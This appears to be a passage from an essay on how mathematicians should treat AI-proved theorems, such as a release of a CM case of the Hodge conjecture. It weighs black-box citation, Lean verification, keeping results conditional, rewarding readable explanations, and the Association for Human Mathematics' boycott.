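Mathematicians already make black-box use of proofs that few people fully know. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem places each of them in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to its proof, in hundreds of papers. Most people who use the theorem know only the list. For example, the known proof that two well-chosen elements can generate any finite simple group goes through the list and checks each kind of group. This proof requires the list to be complete but does not depend on why it is.

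Daniel Gorenstein announced a program for the classification in 1972 and declared the classification complete in 1983. As Calegari recalls, this was premature, because the proof did not cover the quasithin groups, a family of relatively small groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finished that part only two decades later, in two volumes totaling more than a thousand pages. Jean-Pierre Serre, one of the leading mathematicians of the last century, complained in a 2003 interview that specialists used to tell him the missing part was not a gap, just something nobody had written up, and mention an incomplete, unpublished manuscript of 800 pages. Serre could not see how this differed from a gap.

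Many mathematicians cited the theorem in those two decades. The list turned out to be complete, so the results they built on it were safe. They also had some evidence besides the proof, since specialists had searched for new simple groups for years and had stopped finding any. But anyone who thought a complete proof existed was wrong, and Hardwig's conditions help explain the mistake. The specialists were honest and extremely competent, but they were too confident about the part that nobody had finished. Some mathematicians sensibly noted which of their theorems used the classification, so readers would have known which results to re-examine if a new group had turned up.

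The classification is an imperfect precedent for the CM case. Very few people ever knew the whole proof, but each written part had an author who understood it. When Aschbacher and Smith began filling the gap, they knew the methods and could ask others who did. The precedent supports using a theorem that no single person understands, but it gives weaker support for using one with a part that nobody has ever understood, because an error there might be much harder to repair.

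Mathematicians also had to work to make sure people would still understand the proof, because the experts were growing older and few young people were learning their methods. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon started a second proof that would collect the argument in one place and in a consistent style. The first volume appeared in 1994, and there are now at least ten. Axiom's Lean version now gives a separate reason to believe the theorem, but someone who wants to use the methods on a new problem still needs books like these. Calegari thinks OpenAI's papers need the same treatment. He compares the October release to giving a group theorist in 1970 the whole classification as smudged copies scattered over the office floor.

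### What black-box use costs

The most obvious problem is that errors can spread. If a paper relies on 20 theorems, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is about 82%. Every later paper that relies on this one is exposed to the same risk. People who understand a proof reduce this risk because they are more likely to notice when a consequence looks wrong and to know whether they can repair a mistake.

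A Lean proof removes nearly all of this risk from the theorem itself, as long as the formal statement is right. It does not prevent people from misusing the theorem. For example, the CM case covers only rational coefficients, and a later paper might mistakenly use it in an argument that needs integer coefficients. Lean would catch the mistake only if someone had formalised that paper too.

Another drawback is that people cannot reuse a method they do not understand. In Proofs and Prompts' collection of reactions, Roman Sauer describes a model reusing a method that people did understand. One of his favourite tricks is to replace a curved space by an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found the trick, and two papers that grew out of it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing to do with each other. He was stunned, and called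 the solutions deeply creative. The model could use the trick because people had explained it in readable papers. The CM proof may also contain a reusable trick. If its way of keeping an integral away from zero works, someone might use it to construct subvarieties elsewhere, but they would first have to understand it, and a Lean version would not help them do that. They could ask a model to apply the method for them, and Aaronson grants that some people would be happy to leave that work to AI.

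The harm that is hardest to measure is to a whole field, whose members may know more and more theorems but become worse at judging what to try next. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* holds that expert understanding is essential both for using mathematics and for asking new questions. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, made a similar point in a written interview with the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, reported in The Korea Daily's *AI Math Challenges* (2026). She compared open problems to lighthouses that guide research, and said that the ideas found on the way to a solution are achievements too.

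Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, gives an example of what such judgement can achieve. In 1853 the young Bernhard Riemann proposed three topics for a trial lecture, and Gauss picked the one for which Riemann was least prepared. The lecture changed geometry, and decades later Einstein used its ideas in general relativity. Avigad points out that nobody could have trained a model to make such choices by rewarding good outcomes, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to appear.

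A field can lose its sense of direction even when people understand the proofs. Calegari says that the classification reduced interest in finite groups, although rich questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the 26 exceptions, exists at all. He draws the hopeful lesson that mathematicians should stop treating a subject as finished when its famous problem is solved. A Lean proof doesn't reduce this problem and may make it worse, because people who are certain of a theorem have one less reason to read its proof. The problem is a reason to change what mathematicians reward. But Kim would hardly add to it by citing the CM case in a paper, so it is only a weak reason for any one mathematician to avoid a theorem.

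### The debate of autumn 2026

The most widely discussed account of what changed is Tao's *Math 2.0* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, which describes a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. When proofs were rare, journals and universities could reward people for finding them, because it was hard to find one without understanding a good deal. Solving problems was a proxy for more valuable goals. Tao argues that now that proofs are abundant, pursuing the proxy for its own sake has become harmful. Most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, so he does not think mathematics is running out of them. He wants to use AI to support the mathematical community.

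The results delighted many mathematicians. Alex Kontorovich said that a human who had done this would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as science fiction. Despite her complaints, Moshkovitz imagined a heavenly future for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out. Calegari hopes that AI will free mathematicians from narrow technical work and let them combine distant subjects. Others felt a loss. Hugo Duminil-Copin, whom Calegari quotes, found that the release claimed to settle every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

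On 29 October, about 300 people filled the Royal Society's London headquarters to discuss AI's effect on mathematics, and another 700 joined online, according to Luckhurst's *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026). Ben Green, who convened the meeting with Jon Keating, opened it by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat", as Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports. The society's summary presents a range of views on human understanding, publishing and professional recognition. The society did not issue rules about which theorems people may cite, so mathematicians have had to work out their own practices.

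### Keeping results conditional

A cautious author can keep writing "if the CM case holds" until somebody checks the proof. This adds one line and lets readers trace the consequences if the proof fails. At present it seems the right choice for anyone whose main theorem depends on the CM case. Broe and Jiang did not think a condition necessary, but they only mention the theorem.

It is hard to know when to drop the condition. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public website where mathematicians would examine, correct and eventually validate AI-generated proofs. Validation there would be a natural point to start citing a theorem without the condition. But the site would need volunteers with the right expertise, who are already scarce.

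Some mathematicians would object to a special label for theorems proved by AI. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, hold that the requirements for correctness are the same whatever tool people use. Idrissi sees no good reason why a machine should be allowed to prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A. On this view, the condition should depend on how well people have checked a proof, and a long human proof that nobody has refereed deserves it just as much. That seems right, and it also means that a condition on the Unique Games theorem would tell readers very little once somebody has confirmed that the Lean statement is the right one.

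### Asking for a readable account

The advisory group surveyed mathematicians about how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. A week before the October release, it asked the companies to publish significant results responsibly and, before that, to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The group noted that people who prove important theorems usually travel to give talks about them and answer questions. Kra told the JoongAng Ilbo that someone who gets stuck in an OpenAI paper has nobody to ask, and that she would have told a student with such plans to take more time.

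Bessis's experience shows why it matters who writes the account. After leaving academic mathematics to found a company, he announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of his final conference talk, hoping that someone younger would write up the proof. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. A company that releases an unreadable proof may have the same effect, because a mathematician who spends a year making the CM proof clear will not get credit for proving the theorem.

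Better writing would not satisfy the Association for Human Mathematics, which wants to protect mathematics as a human activity. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's first request. The association denies that the release advances mathematics at all and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. Aaronson also wants AI companies to behave better, but he thinks anyone may work on an open problem, including a corporation people dislike. He makes fun of the association's complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" by imagining Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, who sent Hardy many strange new identities.

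A company could also meet a demand for readable papers by asking a model to rewrite a proof in good prose, without any employee understanding it. Requiring a named person who can answer questions, as the older norm for authors does, would be more useful. This would slow releases, and if OpenAI had waited until such a person existed for the CM case, Kim might still be working around the difficulties that the theorem removed.

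### Rewarding people who digest proofs

If finding a proof is no longer good evidence of understanding, universities could reward understanding more directly. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", with new and compelling ones counting about as much as proofs of open problems have in the past. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for the Netherlands dated 27 November, also recommends a higher status for people who digest and communicate results. Calegari wants hiring committees to reward people who return to subjects that AI has already worked on. He thinks rewriting proofs would be fairly thankless on its own, but that mathematicians can also use the new tools to take those subjects further.

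The proposal might especially help young mathematicians. Henry Bradford wrote in Proofs and Prompts that his greatest worry was whether bright young people would still have a reason to spend years learning the craft, and that the community had to agree on a realistic way for them to establish themselves. A doctoral student who clarified the CM proof would learn Hodge theory, theta series and Shimura varieties, and would help everyone who wants to rely on the theorem.

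One problem is how to judge explanations. Tao observes that mathematicians agree very widely on whether a proof is correct but may disagree about what is interesting or fruitful. Judging an explanation is more like judging whether something is interesting or fruitful. Two committees would probably agree on whether someone had proved the Hodge conjecture, but they could rank the same explanations quite differently. A model may also soon write explanations good enough to impress a committee, and explanations would then be as poor a proxy as proofs have become.

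OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on AI results, but members of the Association for Human Mathematics commit not to give AI companies labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity (*Members*). A member who helped run an AI company's workshop on the CM proof would probably break that commitment. Universities and public funders could pay instead, though they did not create the backlog.

Brune and van Erven also make the practical argument that wherever mathematics informs important decisions, for example in cryptography or vaccine trials, a human must understand it well enough to explain it and take responsibility. Much of what can go wrong there, such as a model that does not fit the real world, lies outside the proof, so a Lean check cannot detect it. This is a good argument against black-box use in such settings, but it has much less force for a theorem about abelian varieties,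 because nobody's safety depends on it.

### Declining to use AI results

The Association for Human Mathematics had 808 members on an early October list. By 21 October it had 1,008, with 654 of them in its AI-free caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026), a French report on why the members reject OpenAI's AI. All members promise not to work with commercial AI companies and not to publish text that a model has written. Caucus members also promise not to use AI models in their research. None of these promises mentions citing a theorem that an AI has proved, so even a caucus member could apparently use the CM case in a paper without breaking one.

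The association argues that mathematical progress depends on expertise that people develop through writing and careful thinking, and that automating either the production or the consumption of mathematics undermines that expertise. Someone who accepts this might go further than the association and also avoid using theorems proved by AI. Aaronson thinks the wish to keep AI away from open problems is untenable, because it serves the career interests of some mathematicians, nobody has shown that it would benefit the public, and nobody could enforce it. He is right about enforcement, but expertise matters for more than careers, since the public also has an interest in having people who understand mathematics. Alfes and colleagues object on more practical grounds that blanket bans would drive the use of AI out of sight or into other research communities.

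A mathematician can also insist on human understanding and still use AI. Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said at an MIT panel in November that mathematics must have human understanding to be important. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes an AI-assisted solution to a famous problem that Buckmaster and Alpöge posted that same month.

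A mathematician who refuses to use the CM case would also have to refuse every later paper that depends on it, and would need a reliable way to identify those papers. Even then the theorem would influence her work, because once she has heard that the Hodge conjecture holds for CM abelian varieties, she would not spend years looking for a counterexample among them.
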